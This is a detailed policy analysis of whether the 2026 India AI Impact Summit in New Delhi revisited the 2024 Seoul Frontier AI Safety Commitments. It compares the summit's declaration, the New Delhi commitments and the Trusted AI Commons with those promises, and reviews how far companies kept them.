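# Whether the 2026 India AI Impact Summit revisited the Seoul frontier AI safety commitments

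## What companies promised in Seoul and what India planned for Delhi

Leading AI companies made safety promises in Seoul in May 2024. The published outcomes of the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, do not include a review of whether each company had kept them. People who follow the summits disagree about whether that was a failing.

The Delhi summit was the fourth in a series of international AI summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea and Britain ran the second in Seoul, and France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025. The Bletchley summit dealt with the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. Each later host widened the agenda. After Delhi, enough people criticized India for moving away from frontier risks that Balaraman Ravindran, who led the summit's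 working group on safety, responded on a Carnegie Endowment podcast.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists nine American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven are Cohere from Canada, Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

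The central undertaking was to publish a safety framework: a document in which a company explains which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it regards as intolerable and what it will do when a model reaches that level. The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered promises under three "outcomes". Promises 1 to 5 come under the management of risk, promise 6 under accountability, and promises 7 and 8 under transparency to outsiders. In plain words, the companies said they would:

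1. assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and monitor how close a model is to crossing them;
3. explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds, for example by changing a system's behaviour or by securing the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of unreleased models;
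4. set out what they will do if a model reaches or passes a threshold;
5. keep investing in their ability to do all of the above;
6. hold to promises 1 to 5, with internal governance, named responsibilities and sufficient resources;
7. tell the public how they are carrying out promises 1 to 6;
8. explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

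The companies also affirmed existing good practices, including red-teaming (testing a model for weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it do harm), protecting against insider threats, and giving users ways to tell when AI has generated a sound or an image.

The fourth promise is the strictest. A company may continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below its threshold, and "in the extreme" it will not develop or deploy the model at all. In the UK government release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed this as a commitment to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

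How much the promise restrains a company depends on its threshold, which the company sets itself. The company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. Because there is no common threshold, two companies could both keep the promise even if one released a far more dangerous model than the other. Separately, ministers from 27 countries agreed in Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds, according to *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026), a paper for MP-IDSA, a defence think tank in New Delhi.

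The transparency promises also have exceptions. A company may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would expose sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. It should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government, defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. None of the signatories has its headquarters in India. A company that lets no outsider examine its work could satisfy the wording of the eighth promise by disclosing that fact.

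The Seoul text contains very little on follow-up. Its only deadline was for companies to publish their frameworks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". The text does not appoint anyone to check them or give a task to any summit after Paris. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish an update with their reasons. Lele and Pradhan point out that because the promises are voluntary, nobody can punish a company for breaking them.

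None of the eight promises has an expiry date, however, so the duties to assess models, respect thresholds and report publicly still applied when delegates met in New Delhi. A host had good grounds to ask about them, but the Seoul text did not require any host to do so.

### How Paris handled the deadline

Some signatories expected the French summit to take the matter up. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, said in the Seoul press release that he looked forward to discussing his company's framework there alongside the others. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, had signed in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, published in January 2025, Carnegie Endowment fellow Singer (2025) hoped that more Chinese developers would sign and publish frameworks alongside their Western counterparts.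 Singer argued that companies could then build a provisional international consensus while their governments were unable to agree.

Part of that happened on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, when British officials added names to the official list, according to the change log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page. The news service MLex (2025) identified the added companies as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to 20.

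Several companies published frameworks in the same few days. The deadline seems to have had some effect. In an update that November, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them during 2025. The timing cannot show how many would have done so anyway, and a few companies had started before Seoul.

OpenAI was one of those. It had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and on 7 February 2025 it released *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a progress note on its promises from Bletchley and Seoul. The note explains OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI scored each model before and after applying safeguards, in categories including cybersecurity, autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It could deploy a model only if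 the score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could go on developing one only if that score was "high" or lower. A committee of the board could delay a major release. OpenAI also reported that the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, had evaluated its o1-preview and o1 models. It planned to revise the framework, including the thresholds, later in the year.

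This is the kind of reporting the seventh promise calls for, and it is more specific than the promise requires. But it is OpenAI's own account. A review would have needed someone else to compare the note with the Seoul text and with OpenAI's conduct, and to do the same for the other 19 signatories.

That could have happened in the Paris summit's "Trust in AI" track, which, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, dealt with institutional efforts begun at Bletchley and Seoul, including the company commitments. Very little of this reached the statement that governments signed. In the copy held by the Council of the EU, the signatories commend the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They name no company and do not say whether any had met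 the deadline. The next paragraph lists upcoming meetings where governments would follow up on their own commitments, including a summit in Kigali and a conference in Thailand, but it does not task any of these meetings with examining the companies.

Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris statement, although Britain had negotiated the Seoul commitments and still kept the list of their signatories. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed the statement, and attributes Britain's refusal partly to a lack of practical clarity on global governance.

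Outside groups were left to check whether the companies had kept their promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, built a public tracker and announced on 19 February 2025 that most of the original 16 companies had not fully met their commitments. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group's press release as carried in Journal of Cyber Policy, named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among them. The test was demanding, since a company that published a framework with one element missing would fail. No government had issued its own assessment of any signatory by the time India took over as host, although the only deadline in the Seoul text had passed.

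### What India announced

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, co-chaired the Paris summit and announced there that India would host the next one. Indian officials built the Delhi summit around three principles, which they called sutras after the Sanskrit word for a guiding thread. In the background note from IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, "People" stands for AI that serves human needs, respects cultural differences and is safe to use; "Planet" covers the energy and resources that AI consumes and its uses in climate and environmental work; and "Progress" means sharing the economic benefits, chiefly by widening access to data, computing power and advanced models.

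Beneath the sutras came seven working groups, or chakras ("centres of energy"). One had the title Safe and Trusted AI. The other six dealt with:

- skills and the effect of AI on jobs;
- the inclusion of neglected languages and communities;
- energy-efficient AI;
- AI in scientific research;
- access to computing power, data and other resources;
- uses of AI for economic growth and social good, in fields such as health and farming.

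More than 100 countries took part in the groups, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government briefing from the week before the summit.

Officials deliberately changed the title from "safety" at Bletchley and "action" in Paris to "impact" in Delhi. In the background note, they complained of a gap between what governments had declared about AI and what people had received from it, while a few countries and corporations held most of the capability. They wanted to turn from "high-level political statements to demonstrable impact". An Indian minister of state developed the point at the United Nations on 16 December 2025, in a speech that the Permanent Mission of India to the UN published as *From Action to Impact* (2025). The minister said that for billions of people the central question was now whether AI helped farmers to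 manage climate risk or brought health care to places that lacked it, rather than whether frameworks for AI existed. Success, the minister added, could no longer be measured by the number of declarations signed.

Indian officials used the slogan about moving from statements to results to mean getting useful services to people, though it could also have covered a check on earlier promises. They also focused on different harms from those in the company frameworks that came out of Seoul. The background note lists the new challenges as disrupted employment, worsening bias and rising energy use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the company frameworks deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously.

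Safe and Trusted AI was the group most suited to discussing the Seoul commitments. Ravindran, a professor at the engineering university IIT Madras, chaired it, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. Its background note begins with unequal access to the tools of oversight. Many developing countries cannot test a model before its release, audit an algorithm or detect bias automatically, and officials feared that only technologically advanced regions would be able to oversee AI effectively. They proposed spreading the tools "rather than relying solely on regulatory instruments that may stifle innovation". In an IIT Madras release, Ravindran similarly described the aims as fair access to safety resources and governance guidelines that protect society while leaving room for innovation.

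By December 2025 the plan was more definite. The Press Information Bureau's *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (2025) announced a meeting in Chennai to explore an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South", a shared stock of datasets, benchmarks and governance resources. CeRAI's programme, *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), has two themes, the shared repository and the practical use of governance guidelines. The provisional list of panellists included people who knew the Seoul commitments well, among them staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Britain's AI Security Institute, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Meserole, who in May 2024 had looked forward to turning the commitments into practice, was on the panel about the repository. No session on the programme dealt with whether companies had kept their promises.

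The last opportunity in the published schedule to revisit the Seoul commitments was a roundtable of chief executives on 19 February 2026, the day of the leaders' plenary. *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a Press Information Bureau briefing of 21 January, lists the roundtable in its agenda but gives no subject for it.

India's official papers from before the Delhi summit mention Seoul only in passing. The Embassy of India, Kathmandu (2025), listed the Seoul summit among the meetings whose momentum Delhi would build on. The minister at the United Nations said that "ethics, inclusion, and responsible deployment" gained prominence at Seoul, which fairly describes part of its agenda but omits the companies' promises. The background note, the December announcement and the two government briefings of January and February 2026 do not name Seoul, and none of these six documents mentions company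 safety frameworks.

The companies' promises were probably known in New Delhi. Lele and Pradhan described them on 1 January 2026, seven weeks before the leaders met, and urged India to use the summit to press for voluntary mechanisms with some accountability.

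## What the summit's documents say about company safety

Modi chaired the chief executives' roundtable on 19 February, as planned. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, reports that talks between American technology executives and Indian leaders, at the roundtable and in separate meetings, focused on investment, joint research and supply chains. Even if the executives also discussed the Seoul commitments in private, a return to them would have had public force only if it appeared in a document.

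IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* page lists 12 such documents. Most of them deal with access to AI, skills, energy, climate, science and inclusion. Only one has the word "safety" in its title, and that document concerns children. Four of the 12 relate to how governments and companies should oversee AI systems in general: the Delhi Declaration, the New Delhi commitments, the Framework for the Trusted AI Commons and the Guidance Note on AI Governance.

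### Five ways to revisit a promise

"Revisiting" the Seoul commitments could mean anything from a passing reference to a timetable for inspections. Five possibilities, running roughly from weakest to strongest, are:

1. **Naming.** The document refers to the Seoul commitments, by title or in terms that nobody could mistake.
2. **Collecting.** The host asks the companies to report what they have done, and publishes the answers.
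3. **Judging.** Someone other than the company compares its report and its conduct with the promises, and makes the result public.
4. **Renewing or tightening.** Companies sign the promises again, new companies join them, or the text gains something it lacked, such as a common risk threshold.
5. **Fixing the next check.** The document sets a date for another examination and gives somebody the job.

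Mentioning the Seoul commitments in a summit document takes a host almost no effort, and that is as far as the Paris statement went. A host could also ask every signatory for a progress report, similar to the note OpenAI published. To count as a review, the process would also have to judge whether companies had kept their commitments, which the Midas Project tried to do as an outside group with no official standing.

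The order is rough because a summit could renew the commitments without assessing whether companies had kept them, and companies could then re-sign commitments they had already broken. Scheduling the next check comes last because the Seoul text includes none after the Paris summit.

### The Delhi Declaration

Governments released the Declaration on 21 February 2026, a day later than planned. According to the broadcaster eNCA, the Indian government said it had used the extra day to gain more signatories. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has a section for each of the summit's seven working groups. The section for the Safe and Trusted AI group is titled "Secure and Trusted AI" and has two paragraphs.

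In the opening paragraph, governments describe secure, trustworthy and robust AI as a foundation for public trust and for social and economic benefits, and note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest throughout a system's life. In the second paragraph, they recognise the development of the Trusted AI Commons and its accompanying voluntary guidance note.

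The Declaration comes closest to naming the Seoul commitments with the phrase "industry-led voluntary measures", but the phrase is too general to count as naming them. It fits the New Delhi commitments, announced two days earlier, equally well, and would also fit a company's private code of conduct. A government could still fairly read it as support for the Seoul commitments, since they are the best-known voluntary industry promises in the summit series. But recognising that such measures are important is not a request for companies to do anything or show that they have kept their promises.

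The Delhi Declaration also does not mention the earlier summits. It refers only to "existing international and other initiatives". On this point it is weaker than the Paris statement, which was itself brief. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* reported that the Declaration contained no concrete commitments. The wording supports this, since the word "voluntary" occurs ten times and governments mostly "take note of" or "recognize" the working groups' products.

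The Delhi declaration does not contain the word "safety". In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in Delhi's.

The count shows how the governments' vocabulary changed, but it is a crude measure of what they cared about. It covers government declarations and leaves out the company promises made at Seoul. Some governments had also dropped the word "safety" while continuing the work. Singh and colleagues report that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute a few days after the Paris summit, and that the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Both bodies still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological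 weapons.

The missing word matters because the Declaration does not deal with the same dangers in other terms. It also omits the words "risk" and "frontier", and nothing in it covers what a developer should do when a model becomes dangerous.

Reports differ on how many governments endorsed the text because the list kept growing. On 21 February it had 86 countries and two international organisations, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026), so some reports give 86 and others 88. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91, according to the news agency IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's list has since gained another country and now contains 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a United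 Nations agency, for a total of 92. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, apparently because they counted the two organisations twice.

The text may be so thin partly because its endorsers are so varied. They include the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Ukraine. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* highlights the American endorsement because the United States had not endorsed the Paris statement. It also reports that Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, rejected global governance of AI altogether in his Delhi speech. The United States would probably not have endorsed a text that told companies to submit to an international check.

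A bare mention of Seoul seems less likely to have put off any signatories. India and dozens of other governments had accepted such a mention in Paris a year earlier. Britain did not sign in Paris, but it had negotiated the Seoul commitments itself.

### The New Delhi commitments

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the New Delhi commitments on 19 February, two days before the Declaration appeared. They consist of two voluntary promises by companies. Kumar (2026) reports in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* that Vaishnaw called them a "significant outcome" of the summit.

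One is titled "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage". Companies that sign it agree to study how people use their systems and to publish statistics from anonymised and aggregated data. According to Kumar, they may publish these themselves or through an international collaboration. The ministry, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, wants the figures as evidence for policy on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation". It also hopes they will help governments reduce the risks of technological change. Here, those risks are mainly to workers and economies, whereas the Seoul commitments concern harm that a model itself might make possible.

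The other promise, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", is about testing whether AI systems work across languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests neglect. Companies are to work together on tools and benchmarks, which Kumar describes as flexible. According to The Asia Group, one signatory, Anthropic, announced work of this kind at the summit with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI.

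Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, explain that such testing takes more than translation. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. A health test translated from English into an Indian language may also omit the questions people in India would ask about tuberculosis, which is common there and much rarer in the West. Bhatia and colleagues welcome the promise as clear, though non-binding, but warn that companies could treat it as a formality. They want evaluators to be independent of the companies and detailed results to be published regularly.

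The Asia Group reports that, as follow-up to the New Delhi commitments, companies are to publish their usage findings by the next AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. It mentions no deadline for the language tests. Companies should report progress on both promises through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, in which developers describe how they follow a voluntary code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023.

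Since the Paris summit, the Seoul commitments have lacked a date and a reporting channel. Indian officials evidently thought that leading companies would accept both, and the companies did, at least for statistics about their customers and for language tests. This is limited evidence about what they would have accepted on safety, because publishing aggregate usage data would embarrass a company far less than a public finding that it released a model above its own risk threshold.

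Many of the companies were the same. Singh and colleagues count 13 signatories, and The Asia Group names 11 of them. Seven of these had signed in Seoul:

- Amazon
- Anthropic
- Cohere
- Google
- Meta
- Microsoft
- OpenAI

The other four are Indian developers: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Neither source names the remaining two signatories, so between seven and nine of the companies also signed the Seoul commitments.

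None of the four Indian developers is among the 20 companies on the Seoul list, so asking them to join it would have been one way to renew the commitments. But at least 11 of the 20 Seoul signatories did not sign in Delhi. The known Delhi signatories include no Chinese company, and neither xAI nor Mistral AI, two of the companies that The Midas Project had criticised by name. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, a report for TIME, Perrigo (2026) describes China as "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. Even if India had put the Seoul text before the companies that signed in Delhi, fewer than half of the Seoul signatories would have renewed it.

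Perrigo also notes that the New Delhi commitments made "no overt mention" of earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on the risks of AI. That remark is about governments, not company promises, but Perrigo probably would not have made it if the text had named the Seoul commitments.

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the two promises under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". The label has some merit for language testing, since a medical answer that is sound in English and wrong in Tagalog can hurt somebody. But it is misleading for the two promises as a whole, because neither, as officials and reporters describe it, requires a company to test for severe risks, set a threshold or hold back a model. A company could keep both without having a safety framework. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile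 in Global AI Landscape* (2026) concludes that AI safety "was not a core summit theme" and presents the New Delhi commitments as part of India's wider view of what AI governance could include.

### The Trusted AI Commons and the guidance note

The Safe and Trusted AI working group instead focused on helping people apply the principles of responsible AI. Its framework for the Trusted AI Commons, which the Indian think tank CPPR quotes in *India AI Summit*, is based on the view that most people already agree on these principles but many lack the tools, technical support and institutions to put them into practice. The proposed remedy is an open repository that would link evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments and red-teaming frameworks held in different places. In the Declaration, governments describe it as a platform whose contents "all can access and adapt to their contexts".

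The December announcement had "Safety" in the title, but the final title has "Trusted" instead, similar to the Declaration's change from "Safe" to "Secure". The contents seem to have changed less than the title, and CPPR still describes them as technical safety resources.

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental group that works with the OECD, held a ministerial meeting at the summit with representatives of 44 countries. According to the OECD's *Summary statement of the GPAI Co Chairs* (2026), the group's plans include contributing to the Commons repository and issuing a call for more open-source tools for the OECD's catalogue of ways to test AI.

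Of the summit's products, the Commons is closest to the Seoul commitments, because companies promised in Seoul to assess their models and the Commons is meant to contain tools for doing so. These tools could help a government without a safety institute test a system already on sale to its citizens, but they would not show whether the company had kept its Seoul promises. Checking that would require knowing what the company tested before release, where it set its thresholds and what it did when a model came close to one. Much of that information is held inside the company, and public testing tools cannot reveal it.

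The Commons also does not carry out inspections. Singh and colleagues point out that evaluating models is expensive and that often only large technology firms and state-backed institutes can do it. They suggest that Switzerland use the next summit to discuss a new international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out independent audits. They would have less reason to propose this if the Delhi summit had created an auditor.

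The Declaration mentions the Guidance Note on AI Governance in only half a sentence, as a voluntary document belonging to the Commons. It gives companies no task related to the note.

### The documents against the five tests

The table shows whether the Declaration, the New Delhi commitments and the Commons revisit the Seoul promises in any of the five ways. It draws on the Declaration's text and, for the other two, on accounts by officials, journalists and analysts.

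| | Delhi Declaration | New Delhi commitments | Trusted AI Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the Seoul commitments | No; general support for "industry-led voluntary measures" | No overt mention of earlier work on risk | None described |
| Collecting progress reports | No | Only on usage data and language tests | No; collects testing tools |
| Judging the reports | No | No | No |
| Renewing or tightening the promises | No | No; two new promises on other subjects | No |
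| Fixing the next check | No | Usage data due by the next summit; nothing on safety frameworks | No |

The Hiroshima reporting framework, the channel chosen for usage data under the New Delhi commitments, could in principle also carry companies' reports on their safety frameworks. According to the OECD, the priorities of GPAI's members include widening the reporting framework's scope, making it easier to access and attracting more participants. Reports on safety frameworks would amount to a review of the Seoul commitments only if governments asked about those commitments specifically and appointed someone to assess the answers.

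## The case that Delhi should have reviewed the promises

A few hours after Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi commitments, executives, officials and researchers met at the Imperial Hotel in New Delhi to discuss frontier AI safety. The hosts were the consultancy DGA Group and AI Safety Connect, which holds events on AI safety alongside the international summits. The Tribune's *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety* reports that Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, welcomed the commitments but said they "do not yet address the hard questions". He was referring to how companies make safety decisions, assess risks before releasing a model, and answer for it when things go wrong.

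The companies had already made promises in Seoul on all three subjects. Hodes did not mention those promises in the reported remarks, but anyone who shares the complaint has reason to ask whether the companies kept them.

### The argument for a review

Several critics have supplied parts of the argument, though none of them sets it out in full. It has five steps:

1. The companies made their promises to governments, at a summit.
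2. Some companies have not kept them.
3. Nobody has the job of checking.
4. A promise that nobody checks loses its force.
5. The summits that follow should therefore check.

It is hard to dispute that the companies owe governments an answer, since the British and South Korean governments announced the promises and several signatories used the occasion to present themselves as responsible. In 2025, British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word and called this a breach of trust "with governments and the public".

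It is also well documented that nobody checks whether the promises are kept. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes an "accountability deficit" in which the summits have no secretariat, no governing framework and no way to track promises from one summit to the next. Britain came closest to an official check in July 2025, when a parliamentarian asked the technology department for its assessment of whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments. The minister Feryal Clark gave no assessment, but replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the AI Security Institute was in "ongoing discussions" with developers about their frameworks (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

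Hickok and colleagues warn that commitments without monitoring "risk becoming performative". Baroness Kidron, who signed the parliamentarians' letter, said in a statement that voluntary safety promises "only work if they're transparent".

The last step is to explain why a summit should do the checking, rather than a regulator or a watchdog. One reason is that summits regularly bring governments and chief executives together, and a company would find it harder to ignore a question from the host government than one from a campaign group. India also had no signatory of its own to protect, though it was not a disinterested party. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) point out in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an AI Now Institute essay, that India depends on large technology companies for critical infrastructure while trying to present itself as a leader of countries that want an alternative.

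### What people asked for before the summit

Very few people asked India to review the promises. Most of those who wanted the Delhi summit to take safety more seriously asked for other things.

In their August 2025 letter, the parliamentarians asked Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to change its practices. They did not ask a summit to investigate. In December 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* proposed a "post-deployment review", but this would have reported on the uses and harms of AI in developing countries, not on the companies' promises. Lele and Pradhan came closer to asking for a review of the promises in January 2026, when they called for voluntary mechanisms with some accountability.

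That same month, Deshmukh and colleagues cited the Seoul commitments as an example of what was wrong with the summits. They argue that endorsing voluntary regimes "can create the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before, and that the promises cover a narrow band of future risks and neglect present harms to workers, competition and children. On this view, a review could do harm, because a favorable report would make self-regulation look more credible than it is.

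*Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (2026), which the campaign group Future of Life Institute published the day before the summit opened, includes the Seoul commitments in a timeline of milestones. It recommends more frequent summits, a closed-door briefing for senior officials on a largely automated cyberattack that Anthropic had disclosed, and "commensurate safety guarantees" from developers. It also suggests that emerging economies use their combined market power to demand safety documents from foreign companies. It does not address whether the companies had kept their Seoul commitments.

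Others objected to the breadth of the agenda. Nicolas Miailhe, the other co-founder of AI Safety Connect, worried that seven working groups would dilute what had begun at Bletchley, according to Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*. Lucia Velasco, a researcher affiliated with the Oxford initiative, told the same publication that the leading AI countries and companies needed a smaller forum on the safety of advanced models, alongside a broad one on public benefits. The smaller forum would suit a review of past promises well, but Velasco did not propose such a review.

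AI Safety Connect held three events during the summit week. At the first, Hodes complained that the word "safety" kept disappearing from the titles of these meetings and, he feared, from their agendas, Asianet Newsable reported. The second was the evening at the Imperial Hotel, with panellists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, all from companies that had signed in Seoul. The organisers closed it by asking industry to work towards a shared language on safety, let governments help write the standards, and bring "a commitment, a pilot, or a metric" to the next conversation. The last event, on 20 February, was a panel with the head of the OECD and ministers from Singapore and Malaysia. The organisers' three requests concern future work, and a company could meet all of them without accounting for what it had done since 2024.

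### What critics said afterwards

Requests to check old promises became more explicit after the summit. In February 2026 the Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*, a set of recommendations written with the Centre for Communications Governance in Delhi, asked future summits to "take stock of commitments" and evaluate progress on past ones. The request covers the promises of governments as well as companies and does not single out Seoul.

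Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, does name Seoul in *Building Momentum*. It announced that it would itself track what participants had agreed at each of the four summits and how far they had carried it out. That would fill part of the gap, but Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft were among its founders, so it would be examining companies it has close ties to.

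In July 2026, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) renewed the proposal for two tracks and asked for a more durable secretariat. Bengio is one of its 14 authors. A permanent secretariat could keep checking the promises as the summit moves from one host to the next, which no institution in the series can do now.

The critics whom news agencies quoted mostly wanted more than a review. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), described criticism that the Delhi Declaration was too generic to protect the public. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called it "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took the American endorsement as a sign that the industry approved of the agenda. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, found the commitments "not completely inconsequential"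 and wanted countries to develop them into binding law. Amnesty International also argued that voluntary pledges cannot replace enforceable regulation, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026).

DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary by Konstantinos Komaitis, makes the most detailed argument about enforcement. Komaitis writes that the Declaration has no specific commitments on enforceable safety standards and that the Delhi summit created no means of enforcement. But Komaitis accepts that earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either, and looks to a United Nations dialogue in Geneva to produce them.

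All these critics agree that the Delhi summit left companies unaccountable, but only the Global Network Initiative and its Delhi partner emphasized that summits should check promises made at earlier summits. They did so after Delhi, in their recommendations and in the article by Hickok and colleagues.

### How well the companies kept their word

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check, because anybody can look for the document. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, gives the results of the Midas Project's tracker after the Paris deadline: six of the original 16 companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

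More frameworks followed. By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by an organisation that tests AI models, listed 12 published frameworks from the 20 signatories. Six companies had published nothing that METR counted:

- 01.ai
- Inflection AI
- MiniMax
- Mistral AI
- Technology Innovation Institute
- Zhipu.ai

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in November 2025, counts both as failures, bringing the total to eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones. The number of published frameworks was still 12 in the weeks after the Delhi summit, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund),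 an analysis from the research organisation GovAI.

A year after the only deadline in the Seoul text, between six and eight companies had missed it. Some companies had therefore broken a promise, and a host government could have established this from public sources.

Having a framework does not show that a company behaves safely. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies. Two of them, Mistral AI and xAI, had signed the Seoul commitments. xAI had a framework on METR's list, and Mistral AI did not. But the index grades safety practice in general, so a failing grade does not prove that a company broke the Seoul commitments.

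#### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The promises about transparency are harder to judge, as a dispute over Google showed. On 25 March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a safety report. Two weeks later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. Twenty-two days after the release, Google published a short model card, a document about a model's design and testing. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. According to TIME, Google mentioned outside testers in this document but did not name them or say whether Britain's AI Security Institute was among them.

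That omission was central to PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which the campaign group published on 29 August with the names of 60 parliamentarians, a total that later rose to 63. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They demanded that it treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and say which governments and independent groups test each model, and when.

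Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, "including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and that outside testers had checked the model. It told TIME that the testers included the AI Security Institute and three private groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that the institute had received the model only after its release. A Google executive had earlier explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental", though Google had by then offered the model to all its free users.

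Google can defend the delay because the Seoul text requires companies to assess a model before release, which Google says it did, but sets no deadline for publishing the results. PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information* is more careful than the letter on this point, and says that the late report broke the "spirit" of the first promise. It alleges an explicit violation only of the eighth, under which companies explain how outsiders take part in their assessments. PauseAI has the stronger argument here, since reporters had asked Google directly about government testing and Google took about five months to answer clearly. But the eighth promise has no deadline either, and nobody had the authority to rule on what it requires.

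Other signatories had similar lapses. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and that researchers criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4 as too thin. At the end of August 2025, xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4, which it had launched in July.

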